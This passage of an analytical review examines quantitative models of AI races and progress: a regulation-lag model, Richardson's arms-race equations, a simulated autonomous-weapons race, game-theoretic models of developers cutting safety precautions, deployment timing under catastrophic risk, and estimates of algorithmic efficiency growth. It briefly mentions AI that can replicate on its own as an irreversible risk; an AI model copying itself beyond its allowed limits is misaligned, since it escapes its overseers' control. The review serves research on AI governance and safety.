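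The conclusion about shape also assumes that the limiter responds immediately, although the team stresses elsewhere that governments respond late. Suppose the limiter does nothing for five units of time and from then on responds to the gap as it was five units earlier. When it first acts, the gap is about 12 times as large as the one it is responding to. Even with b = 0.75, capacity then grows exponentially, eventually at a continuous rate of about 40 percent per unit of time, compared with 50 percent without a limiter. With a delay of only one unit, capacity would still level off.

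This school is right that a missing delay can matter more than a slightly wrong value for b. But adding the delay to the diagram isn't enough, because the delay's effect depends on its length. In the small model, the limiter can also catch up at any time. In reality, some events may be irreversible. The team itself mentions open-source releases, which are hard to undo, and AI that can replicate on its own.

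### Precise numbers for vague quantities

A long-standing objection to system dynamics is that putting exact numbers on poorly understood concepts makes them look settled. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that being specific is different from being confident. They found that building the model made them aware of more things they didn't know. They became uncomfortable with assumptions they had never examined once they had to make them precise enough to calculate with.

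Someone who turns the claim "public grievance leads to regulation" into an equation has to specify details the claim leaves open, including how long the grievance must last, how much of it fades before a law passes, and whether lobbying reduces the grievance itself or only its effect on politicians.

The reply is convincing about the people who build a model, but less so about those who only use it. The team designed its adjustable settings mainly for activists and policymakers, who will see curves move without working through the arguments behind them. To keep the diagram readable, the team also put some logic in background code and made only selected parameters easy to adjust. The other parameters are accessible and documented, but a casual user will probably not look for them.

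The 0 to 1 scales are also hard to interpret. Two people who set public grievance at 0.6 may have different levels of anger in mind. The choice of scale for capability cancels out in Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, but it doesn't when a model subtracts one quantity from another, as the small model does with capacity and its limiter. If capability is 0.6 and regulation is 0.5, the gap is 0.1. If another modeller scores the same laws at 0.3, the gap is three times as large, and no measurement could show which score is correct.

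*The Limits to Growth* partly remedied false precision by leaving the vertical scales off its graphs, so that readers would pay attention to the shapes of the curves and not the values.

### Which interventions have the most effect

WillPetillo and colleagues do draw practical conclusions from their model. The path from an AI incident to regulation has many steps, and pressure for action weakens and slows at each one. They therefore consider it critical to reduce the loss or delay, and suggest that the speed and transparency of incident response are "among the highest-leverage governance variables in the model". On this view, a transparency law that looks too weak to matter could be important if it helps governments respond sooner to later incidents. Steps that amplify the pressure would matter even more, such as the public overreacting to an incident or politicians going further than voters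 demanded.

A calculation with invented numbers supports part of this: amplifying the pressure at one step helps more than eliminating the loss there. If each of five steps passes on 70 percent of the pressure it receives, about 17 percent reaches the end. Eliminating the loss at one step raises that to 24 percent, while amplifying the pressure by half at that step raises it to 36 percent.

However, the result is the same whichever of the five steps improves, so the chain alone can't show that transparency deserves more effort than, say, limits on lobbying. That depends on how far each step could be improved and what the improvement would cost.

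A sensitivity analysis could have tested some of these claims, but the team had limited time and tools and left it for later. Until somebody does one, the claims about leverage are hypotheses drawn from the diagram. They may well be good hypotheses, and researchers can use them to decide what to measure. But the team has not shown that the same interventions still rank highest when the parameters change, which is what formal tests of policy rankings check. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, quotes Forrester's view that people should judge a model by its suitability for a particular purpose. By that standard, the AI Safety Camp model is better suited to organising research than to choosing between campaigns.

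The team also expects a sensitivity analysis to reveal mistakes, because it regards results that require precise parameter values as a sign of modelling error. That suspicion is sensible for many systems but could be misleading for AI. The research equation switches from slowing to runaway growth at r = 1, and the team's small model changes behaviour at b = a. If the real process has a threshold like these, an accurate model will be sensitive to small parameter changes near it, and modellers who revise their equations until that sensitivity disappears could remove the feature they most need to understand.

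## Arms-race models and their parameters for rivalry and safety

The AI Safety Camp's small model switches from levelling off to runaway growth when one coefficient exceeds another. The best-known model of rivalry between countries switches in the same way. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began developing it while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares its influence on the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics.

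### Richardson's equations

The model describes two countries, whose stocks of arms are x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction strengths, k and l, measure how fast each country arms in response to the other's arms. The burdens, a and b, measure how much each country's build-up is slowed by the expense of keeping the arms it already has. The grievances, g and h, are the rates at which each country would arm if neither had any weapons.

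To see when the build-up stops, suppose that the second country acquires one extra unit of arms. The level at which the first country would stop arming then rises by k/a. That rise in turn increases the second country's stopping level by l/b times as much. After one trip around the loop, the original unit has led to kl/(ab) further units. If this number is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and both countries settle down. If it is above 1, each round is larger and their arms grow without limit. The condition for stability is therefore

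ab > kl

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reach the same condition by solving the equations. As with Burtsev's linked developers, stability depends on the whole network. For example, with invented values of 1 for each burden and 0.6 for each reaction strength, any two countries on their own would reach a steady state, but three countries that all reacted to one another would not.

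The next table uses invented numbers for two identical countries that start with no arms. Burden and grievance are both 1, so the equilibrium is 1/(1 − k).

| Reaction strength, k | Arms after 2 units of time | After 10 | After 50 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 7.9 | 18 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 2.1 | 13 | 224 | None |

Raising the reaction strength from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the equilibrium. At 1.05, the formula gives −20, but arms that start at zero or above move away from that value and never settle. The first few observations would barely distinguish the three cases, just as they would barely distinguish the invented growth paths for algorithmic efficiency on either side of r = 1.

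The result also depends on what each country reacts to. Richardson considered a version in which each country responds to the difference between its rival's arms and its own. A country's own arms then reduce its reaction as well as adding to its burden, and the build-up always stops. He rejected this version as a full description because arms races do occur.

### What real arms races reveal about the coefficients

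Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that both alliances had the same reaction strength and the same burden. Adding the two equations then implies that total defence spending should rise each year in proportion to how far it exceeds some fixed level.

The best fit puts that level at about £195 million. Spending exceeded it by £4 million in 1909, £10 million in 1910, £20 million in 1911, £44 million in 1912 and £94 million in 1913, so the excess roughly doubled every year. This implies that reaction strength exceeded burden by about 0.73 a year, which puts the two alliances well inside the unstable region.

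Richardson's fit is impressive, but it is a line with two adjustable parameters drawn through only four data points. The data also determine only the difference between reaction strength and burden, just as steady growth determines only the ratio λ/β. Smith points out that the same exponential growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or from both sides responding to a third country.

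Later attempts to estimate the coefficients have mostly been disappointing. *Arms Race Modeling* tested twelve pairs of spending records that people commonly describe as arms races, and in most of them the two sides' spending was statistically independent.

Researchers who have studied India and Pakistan disagree even on the sign of each country's reaction to the other's military spending. Sheikh and Aslam (2015) review this work in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* Hollist in 1977 and Oren in 1994 both found negative reactions, meaning that higher spending by one country went with lower spending by the other. Deger and Sen found in 1990 that Pakistan responded to India but not the reverse. In 1999, Dunne and colleagues found positive reactions on both sides, and so did Sheikh and Aslam for 1972 to 2010. According to Smith, the evidence for a stable relationship was better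 than usual for 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

Some of this disagreement comes from choices that Richardson's equations leave open. Researchers have to decide whether to measure arms by spending, spending as a share of GDP, or number of warheads, and how long to assume a country takes to react. Even a well-measured coefficient can have several meanings. Smith notes that the burden coefficient, a, could represent economic exhaustion, the speed at which a country moves towards a target, or bureaucratic inertia. A modeller borrowing a value for an AI race would need to know which of these it represents, because one might apply to AI developers when the others do not.

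Some researchers have drawn the coefficients at random instead. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) relaxed the usual restrictions on the coefficients to allow for alliances and peacekeeping, and many of its simulations failed to converge. Such a result depends heavily on the ranges from which the coefficients are drawn. If a modeller draws all four independently from the same range, kl exceeds ab in about half of the runs, regardless of how the real countries behave.

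### A simulated race for autonomous weapons

*Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023) simulates two fictional nations that compete to build autonomous military systems such as drones. Wilmes wrote it as a master's thesis at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and based the model on an existing system dynamics version of Richardson's equations. Nation A is the established power. Nation B is poorer and has worse technology, but its economy grows faster and it requires less human control over its weapons.

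The main stocks are the systems each nation has under development and those it has in service. The simulation also tracks the average quality of these systems, which combines their general technological sophistication with their level of autonomy. The main causal chains are:

- A has more or better systems → B sees a larger threat → B orders more systems → A sees a larger threat (a reinforcing loop)
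- a larger gap with the rival → more money for autonomous systems → less money for other weapons
- more systems → more operators and maintenance staff → higher defence spending

Each nation aims for a multiple of the number of systems it believes its rival has. If A wants 1.2 times as many as B, and B wants to match A, no pair of numbers of systems can satisfy both. GDP and AI research follow paths set outside the model, so an arms race cannot speed up AI progress, unlike in most models of AI research.

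Wilmes varied 66 parameters, 33 for each nation, and based their ranges on a mixture of data, estimates and assumptions. The table gives some examples.

| Parameter | Nation A | Nation B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial GDP | $2 to $20 trillion | $0.8 to $2 trillion | Data on real countries |
| Initial autonomous systems | 1,000 to 5,000 | 100 to 1,500 | Data on real countries |
| Training cost per person | $5,000 to $25,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Data on real countries |
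| Time to change the desired margin over the rival | 0.7 to 2 years | 0.7 to 2 years | Estimate |
| Operators per system | 0.5 to 10 | 0.01 to 2 | Estimate |
| Error in judging the rival's stock | 25 percent either way | 25 percent either way | Assumption |
| Shape of AI progress | S-curve | S-curve | Adjusted until it behaved as expected |

Wilmes ran 5,000 simulations of 30 years each, using a sampling method that spreads the draws evenly across each range. A run counted as an arms race if either nation's defence spending, as a share of GDP, rose by more than 50 percent within five years. About 40 percent of the runs met this threshold. Both nations exceeded it in 79 percent of these runs, and only one did in the rest.

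Races were more common when both nations reacted quickly, when nation B started with few weapons and when B's AI improved fast. But an algorithm that searched for the combinations of parameter values that produced races found a rule that covered only about a quarter of the races.

In about 29 percent of all runs, at least one nation's defence spending passed 46 percent of GDP, which Wilmes considers extreme. All of these runs count as arms races, so discarding them would reduce the share of races from 40 percent to about 15 percent. Wilmes keeps them because the purpose is to find the conditions under which races happen, not to predict how often they will. The 40 percent is a share of the combinations that Wilmes tried, so it is not the probability of an arms race.

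*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) compares several policies. The winner is the nation whose systems have the greatest combined effectiveness at the end of the run.

| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races that A wins | Other runs that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 percent | 26 percent | 50 percent |
| Both nations limit autonomy | 29 percent | 12 percent | 49 percent |
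| A obstructs B | 10 percent | 87 percent | 85 percent |
| Each obstructs the other | 0 percent | – | 97 percent |

Under the limit on autonomy, a system can act only after a human approves. This makes races less common but worse for A, because nations that can no longer compete on autonomy compete on numbers instead. Obstruction means cutting off the rival's funding, skilled researchers and components. It performs well partly because the simulation assumes that it always works and costs nothing.

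The same is true of a main finding about who wins. A tends to lose when it needs many more people than B to operate its systems, which Wilmes and van Waas attribute to higher ethical standards. At the middle of the estimated ranges, A needs about five times as many operators per system. If autonomous systems needed similar numbers of people in both countries, this disadvantage would largely disappear.

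### When rivals choose how careful to be

Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Game theorists assume the opposite, that each side works out what its rivals will do and chooses its best response. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used this approach to study AI developers who can get ahead by cutting corners on safety. The model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*, works as follows:

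- Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus *enmity* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

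The capability range, µ, determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. If µ is 10, teams usually differ in capability by more than the one point a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 0.5, any team can overtake any other by dropping enough precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is when no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team then lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Each extra win is worth the safety level times enmity. The cost is that the team is more likely to cause a disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

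safety level = µ / (enmity × n)

or at full safety, if this formula gives more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent.

If each team in the model knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to take enough risk to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake it. The winner's safety level is its capability lead divided by enmity, so it takes almost no precautions when the top two teams are almost equal.

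The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 | 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 1 | 4 | 0 percent | 8 percent | 23 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
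| 0.5 | 2 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |

Knowing more about rivals can therefore raise the risk. When µ = 4 and enmity is 1, publishing everyone's capabilities nearly triples the risk compared with each team knowing only its own. With private capabilities, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, whereas with public capabilities it takes risks whenever one rival is close behind, which is more likely. But publishing capabilities makes the race safer when enmity and µ are both low, as the fourth row shows.

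The effect of extra teams also depends on what teams know about capabilities. More teams always make the race more dangerous if capabilities are public or completely unknown. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can raise or lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent when µ = 2 but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent when µ = 6. The risk falls in the second case because the winner is less likely to have low capability when there are more teams.

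### When a small lead does not decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider this extreme, because luck and choices about which approach to pursue also affect who succeeds. They add a parameter for *decisiveness*, m, which sets how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. In one common formula of this kind, the leader of two teams wins with probability

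1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 73 percent of the time if m = 10 and about 52 percent if m = 1. Armstrong and colleagues' version corresponds to an infinite m.

When teams learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart have less reason to compete and take more care, while those that are nearly equal cut corners to get ahead. When decisiveness is high, the added risk from closely matched teams can outweigh the added care from the others, making public information more dangerous than private information. When decisiveness is lower, cutting corners gives a smaller advantage, and all but the most closely matched teams become much more careful. Emery and colleagues find that public information is then often safer, because teams that don't know where they stand keep taking risks.

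For most parameter values, they also find that a more decisive race is at least as dangerous as a less decisive one. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they count the losers' safety levels as well as the winner's, because a losing team's AI could also cause a disaster. The risk rises when overall safety depends more on the losers, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners and partly because each team can rely on the others' precautions.

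A government deciding whether to make AI companies disclose their capabilities would therefore need to know how decisive the race is, as well as how hostile the companies are and how much they could gain by taking fewer safety precautions.

### How fast safety research works

The previous two models have no clock: teams choose a safety level once. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and waiting makes it safer. The probability that it is safe after τ years of research is

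π = 1 − e^(−ρτ)

where ρ is the safety-learning rate. (Tan calls it λ, the usual symbol for the parallelism exponent.) At ρ = 0.1, this probability reaches 39 percent after five years. At ρ = 0.3, it reaches 78 percent.

Suppose that the winner takes everything. Deployment costs I, safe AI is worth V to whoever deploys first, and a catastrophe costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

first to deploy = πV − (1 − π)D − I

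other player = −(1 − π)D

A player prefers to go first when the upper payoff exceeds the lower one. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the condition is

V > I/π

The size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. If it is large enough, players deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". Sharing the prize would raise the threshold, and an equal split would remove the incentive to go first.

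Faster safety learning raises π, which lowers the threshold, so players deploy sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 1 and that V starts at 0.5 and grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. At ρ = 0.1, players deploy after 6.9 years, with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. At ρ = 0.3, they deploy after 4.8 years, with a 24 percent chance. Faster learning still reduces the risk, but earlier deployment offsets part of the reduction. If players had still waited 6.9 years, the chance would have been 12.5 percent.

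Gan's scenario depends on a similar parameter, as do models of moratoriums and optimal safety spending. Tan treats the learning rate as fixed and equal for both players, but developers choose how much to spend on safety research, and one that expects to deploy sooner may spend less.

The cancellation also depends on the assumption, implied by Tan's payoffs, that if one player waits, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. If waiting sometimes persuaded the rival to wait too, it would lower the chance of catastrophe, and the size of D would matter again. Tan contrasts the model with one RAND published in 2025, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, a severe enough catastrophe can make cooperation stable.

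### What the players do not know and what the modeller does not know

The columns of Armstrong and colleagues' table differ in what the *teams* know, which changes how they behave. They don't represent a *modeller's* uncertainty about µ or enmity. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the modeller thinks µ is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The risk is either 67 or 23 percent, so the modeller should estimate 45 percent. Using the column in which no team knows any capability would give 25 percent, which is wrong because the teams know more than the modeller does.

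The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in what new information changes. If the modeller learns that µ is 4, the estimate falls to 23 percent, but the race is as dangerous as before. If the teams learn something new about one another, the danger itself can change. A public report on AI companies' capabilities would help forecasters, and it might also make the companies more careful or more reckless.

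One parameter in Wilmes's simulation involves both kinds of uncertainty. Inside the model, a nation that overestimates its rival's stock by 25 percent builds more weapons as a result. The range of 25 percent either way reflects Wilmes's own doubt about how large such mistakes are. More research on military intelligence could narrow that range without making any nation's estimates more accurate.

Tan's players know how safe their AI is, but real developers may not. In the example above, if the true learning rate is 0.1 but both players believe it is 0.3, they deploy after 4.8 years, expecting a 24 percent chance of catastrophe when the true chance is 62 percent. An outside observer could not tell from the deployment date alone whether the players were right.

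### Which safety parameters have data behind them

Richardson's coefficients can be estimated from decades of spending records, although those records agree poorly. In the models where rivals choose their safety level or deployment date, only the number of teams is easy to observe, and a modeller still has to decide which developers are close enough to the front to count. None of the three papers bases its values for the capability range, enmity, decisiveness or the safety-learning rate on measurements. Tan describes both the cost of catastrophe and the probability of safe deployment as unobservable in practice.

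Some indirect evidence might exist. Benchmark scores show how far apart developers' systems are, but the capability range is the size of those gaps relative to what a developer would gain by abandoning all its precautions. Estimating it would therefore also require data on how long safety work delays a release. A record of how often the developer with the most staff and chips produced the best system would provide some evidence about decisiveness, although a contest for the best product of the year may be less decisive than a race to build the first AI of a new kind.

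Tan's safety-learning rate is harder to estimate because it concerns a catastrophe that has never happened, in systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can measure how quickly known failures become rarer in tests, but this would be evidence about the parameter only if the same research also prevented catastrophic failures.

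## What past growth can reveal about returns to research

The return to research is easier to study than the safety-learning rate, because developers have been improving AI algorithms for years and outsiders can estimate how much effort that took. But when efficiency and effort both grow steadily, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives only the ratio λ/β. This ratio shows whether fully automated research would accelerate, but not how quickly.

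### Two explanations of the same history

Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year while research effort has grown 2.4-fold a year. The continuous growth rates are 110 and 88 percent, so the return to research is their ratio, 1.25. This could be because researchers never duplicate one another's work but improvements quickly get harder to find (λ = 1, β = 0.8). It could also be because researchers duplicate a lot of work but improvements get harder to find only slowly (λ = 0.25, β = 0.2).

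Both explanations fit steady growth exactly. If λ = 1, the growth rate of A is proportional to L × A^(−0.8). If λ = 0.25, it is proportional to L^0.25 × A^(−0.2), which is the fourth root of the same quantity. When growth is steady, the quantity and its fourth root are both constant, so another fifty years of steady growth would not help to choose between the explanations.

The explanations lead to very different forecasts once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the table, efficiency initially grows at a rate of threefold a year in both cases.

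| | λ = 1, β = 0.8 | λ = 0.25, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, λ/β | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| r = 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Rise in efficiency after 1 year | 3.5-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Rise in efficiency after 4 years | 38,000-fold | 140-fold |
| Mathematical singularity | About 4.5 years | About 18 years |

A sudden change in research effort could distinguish the two cases. Suppose the lab had doubled its effort overnight, before automation, and then let it grow at the old rate. In either case, efficiency would eventually be 2.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been. After one year, however, it would be 1.8 times as high if λ = 1, but only 1.2 times as high if λ = 0.25. The ratio of the exponents therefore determines the eventual gain from extra effort, and their individual values determine how quickly it arrives. To use this test, researchers would have to find a large jump in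 effort at a time when little else changed.

### A ceiling on parallel work

A low λ is one way limits on parallel research could delay a singularity. At λ = 0.25, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up discovery by only 19 percent. Even with a low λ, though, the standard equation allows progress to be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI, finds this implausible and argues for a stricter limit. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to try out changes and learn from the results before making more. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, and a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating one another's work.

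Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning tools for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, these tools limit how much research effort a lab can use productively.

A simplified version shows what this does to the forecast. Suppose that the ceiling rises in proportion to A^φ, where φ is an invented parameter, and that the lab is already at the ceiling when AI takes over. The ceiling then replaces the number of AI researchers in the research equation, and r becomes 1 + λφ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8:

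- If φ is 1 or more, the ceiling keeps up with the number of AI researchers, and the singularity still arrives after 4.5 years.
- If φ is 0.9, it arrives after about 9 years.
- If φ is 0.8, efficiency keeps tripling every year and there is no singularity.
- If φ is 0.7, growth slows down.

The return to research is 1.25 in all four cases. According to Trammell, a return above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though a return below 1 still rules one out. Past growth contains little information about φ if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. The ceiling could also rise sharply when AI takes over research, since copies of an AI system can share code and experiment logs without years of training. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could still reach the new ceiling, although this would take longer.

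### Estimates of the return to research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reviewed ways of estimating returns to research in *Estimating idea production* (2024). Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that β is above zero in software and AI, as it is in industries from farming to semiconductors. Early estimates, including Epoch AI's for computer vision, did not settle whether the return to research is above 1.

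Another way to estimate the return is to compare efficiency with cumulative research effort. If doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency, the return is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, the return is 2. This avoids measuring growth rates directly, but it doesn't separate λ from β. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate, so both methods measure λ/β.

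Later work has mostly revised the inputs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that published estimates of the returns for AI software fall on both sides of 1, and that analyses of a software intelligence explosion have relied on an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Ho's best guess is now that it grows tenfold each year, and he expects this to raise the estimated returns several-fold. If nothing else changes, the growth-rate formula gives only a 2.1-fold increase, because it uses the logarithm of yearly growth.

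Published estimates of annual efficiency growth include both 1.5-fold and tenfold, a range still wide enough to change the conclusion. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in calibrating their threshold, the return is 0.37 at the lower growth rate and 2.1 at the higher one.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The estimates in the table come from four pieces of work. Gundlach and colleagues ran training experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to data on existing AI models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* fitted one to scores from many benchmarks. The last row is Ho's personal best guess. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training covers later stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

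| Estimate | Training covered | Yearly growth in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Pretraining | 1.5-fold | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest scale | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

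The range for Ho and colleagues is a 95 percent confidence interval, whereas Ho's own range is an 80 percent interval based on judgement.

Scale explains part of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16. The measured advantage of an innovation like this grows each year because training runs get bigger. If the pattern continued at larger scales, 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute would raise measured efficiency 1.9-fold a year, even if nobody discovered anything new.

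The ratio method would attribute all of that gain to researchers. It would also overstate how fast efficiency could grow after automation if the lab had no additional chips. But the evidence for the pattern comes from runs of at most 10^18 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from them to 10^23. Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different algorithms.

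Estimates also differ in what they count as progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations using up to 10^19 operations. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. An estimate that held the data fixed would miss most of this gain.

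Paying for training data can also distort measures of research effort. AI companies buy data from outside firms such as Surge AI, which had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. Counts of a lab's own researchers leave out the work these firms do. If spending on data has grown faster than the rest of research effort, the estimated return is too high.

Some methods are also sensitive to small samples or strong assumptions. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If software improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 240 million-fold in a year. Fitting a model to more systems avoids such implausible estimates, but Ho and colleagues' model assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued that relaxing this assumption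 could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

Agreement between estimates can therefore be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of different quantities, which all imply that the compute or cost needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. One is based on the compute needed to reach a performance threshold, one is based on the prices of open models, and one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

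### Guessed training compute

Most of these methods rely on training compute figures, which developers rarely publish. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that outside estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's models have typically been too high. IT之家's Chinese news report on his post, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), says that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer.

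A model that reached its capability with less compute than outsiders thought must be more efficient than they thought. Whether efficiency has also grown faster than they thought depends on which models they misjudged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute grew 12-fold in a year and outsiders believe training compute grew fourfold. They would conclude that efficiency tripled. If the newer model used half as much compute as they believe, training compute only doubled and efficiency grew sixfold. If research effort tripled over the same year, this correction raises the estimated return to research from 1 to 1.6. But if they also overestimated the older model's compute by the same factor, training compute did grow fourfold, and efficiency tripled as they concluded.

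The overestimates extend to older models. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model (Willison, 2025). Still, if growth in training compute has slowed, outsiders who assume it continues at four- to fivefold a year will overestimate compute by more each year. In that case the published growth rates for efficiency are probably too low, which would fit Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability.

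This bias is smaller if researchers use the same guesses to estimate how capability rises with compute. Overestimating the newest models' compute makes compute look less effective than it is. A given gain in capability then seems to require more effective compute, which raises the estimate of efficiency growth.

### When growth is not steady

The ratio method is exact only when the growth rate of efficiency is constant. The research equation implies that

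speed-up = λ × growth rate of L − β × growth rate of A

where the speed-up is the proportional rate at which A's growth rate is itself rising. If growth is steady, the speed-up is zero and the two terms on the right are equal, which gives the usual ratio. Otherwise,

λ/β = (growth rate of A / growth rate of L) + speed-up / (β × growth rate of L)

The extra term depends on β, which cannot be estimated from steady growth. Suppose efficiency and effort are both growing threefold a year, so the simple ratio is 1, but the growth rate of efficiency is itself rising by 20 percent a year. The true return is then 1.2 if β = 0.8 and 1.8 if β = 0.2.

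In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

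A break this sharp could, in principle, help separate λ from β. If the growth rate of efficiency had really risen sevenfold within a few months, difficulty would have had little time to change, so research effort must have jumped. It would have had to jump sevenfold if λ = 1, but about 2,400-fold if λ = 0.25. Taken at face value, the data would be strong evidence against a low λ.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from bigger training runs and from research done years earlier. If so, comparing progress in 2026 with research effort in 2026 would give the wrong exponent.

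Converting loss into efficiency is also hard because text is never completely predictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and that the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to effective compute raised to the power −0.05. The improvement requires about 10 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero, and about 3,300 times as much if the floor is 0.6. As loss approaches the floor, progress in efficiency could speed up even while the loss curve flattens.

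The break may partly be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, the units that its models predict, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Zvi doubts it.

The loss figures, even if accurate, leave out post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but IT之家 gives their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. So OpenAI's models improved quickly while pretraining loss fell slowly. If A includes post-training, its growth rate probably changed by much less than a factor of seven.

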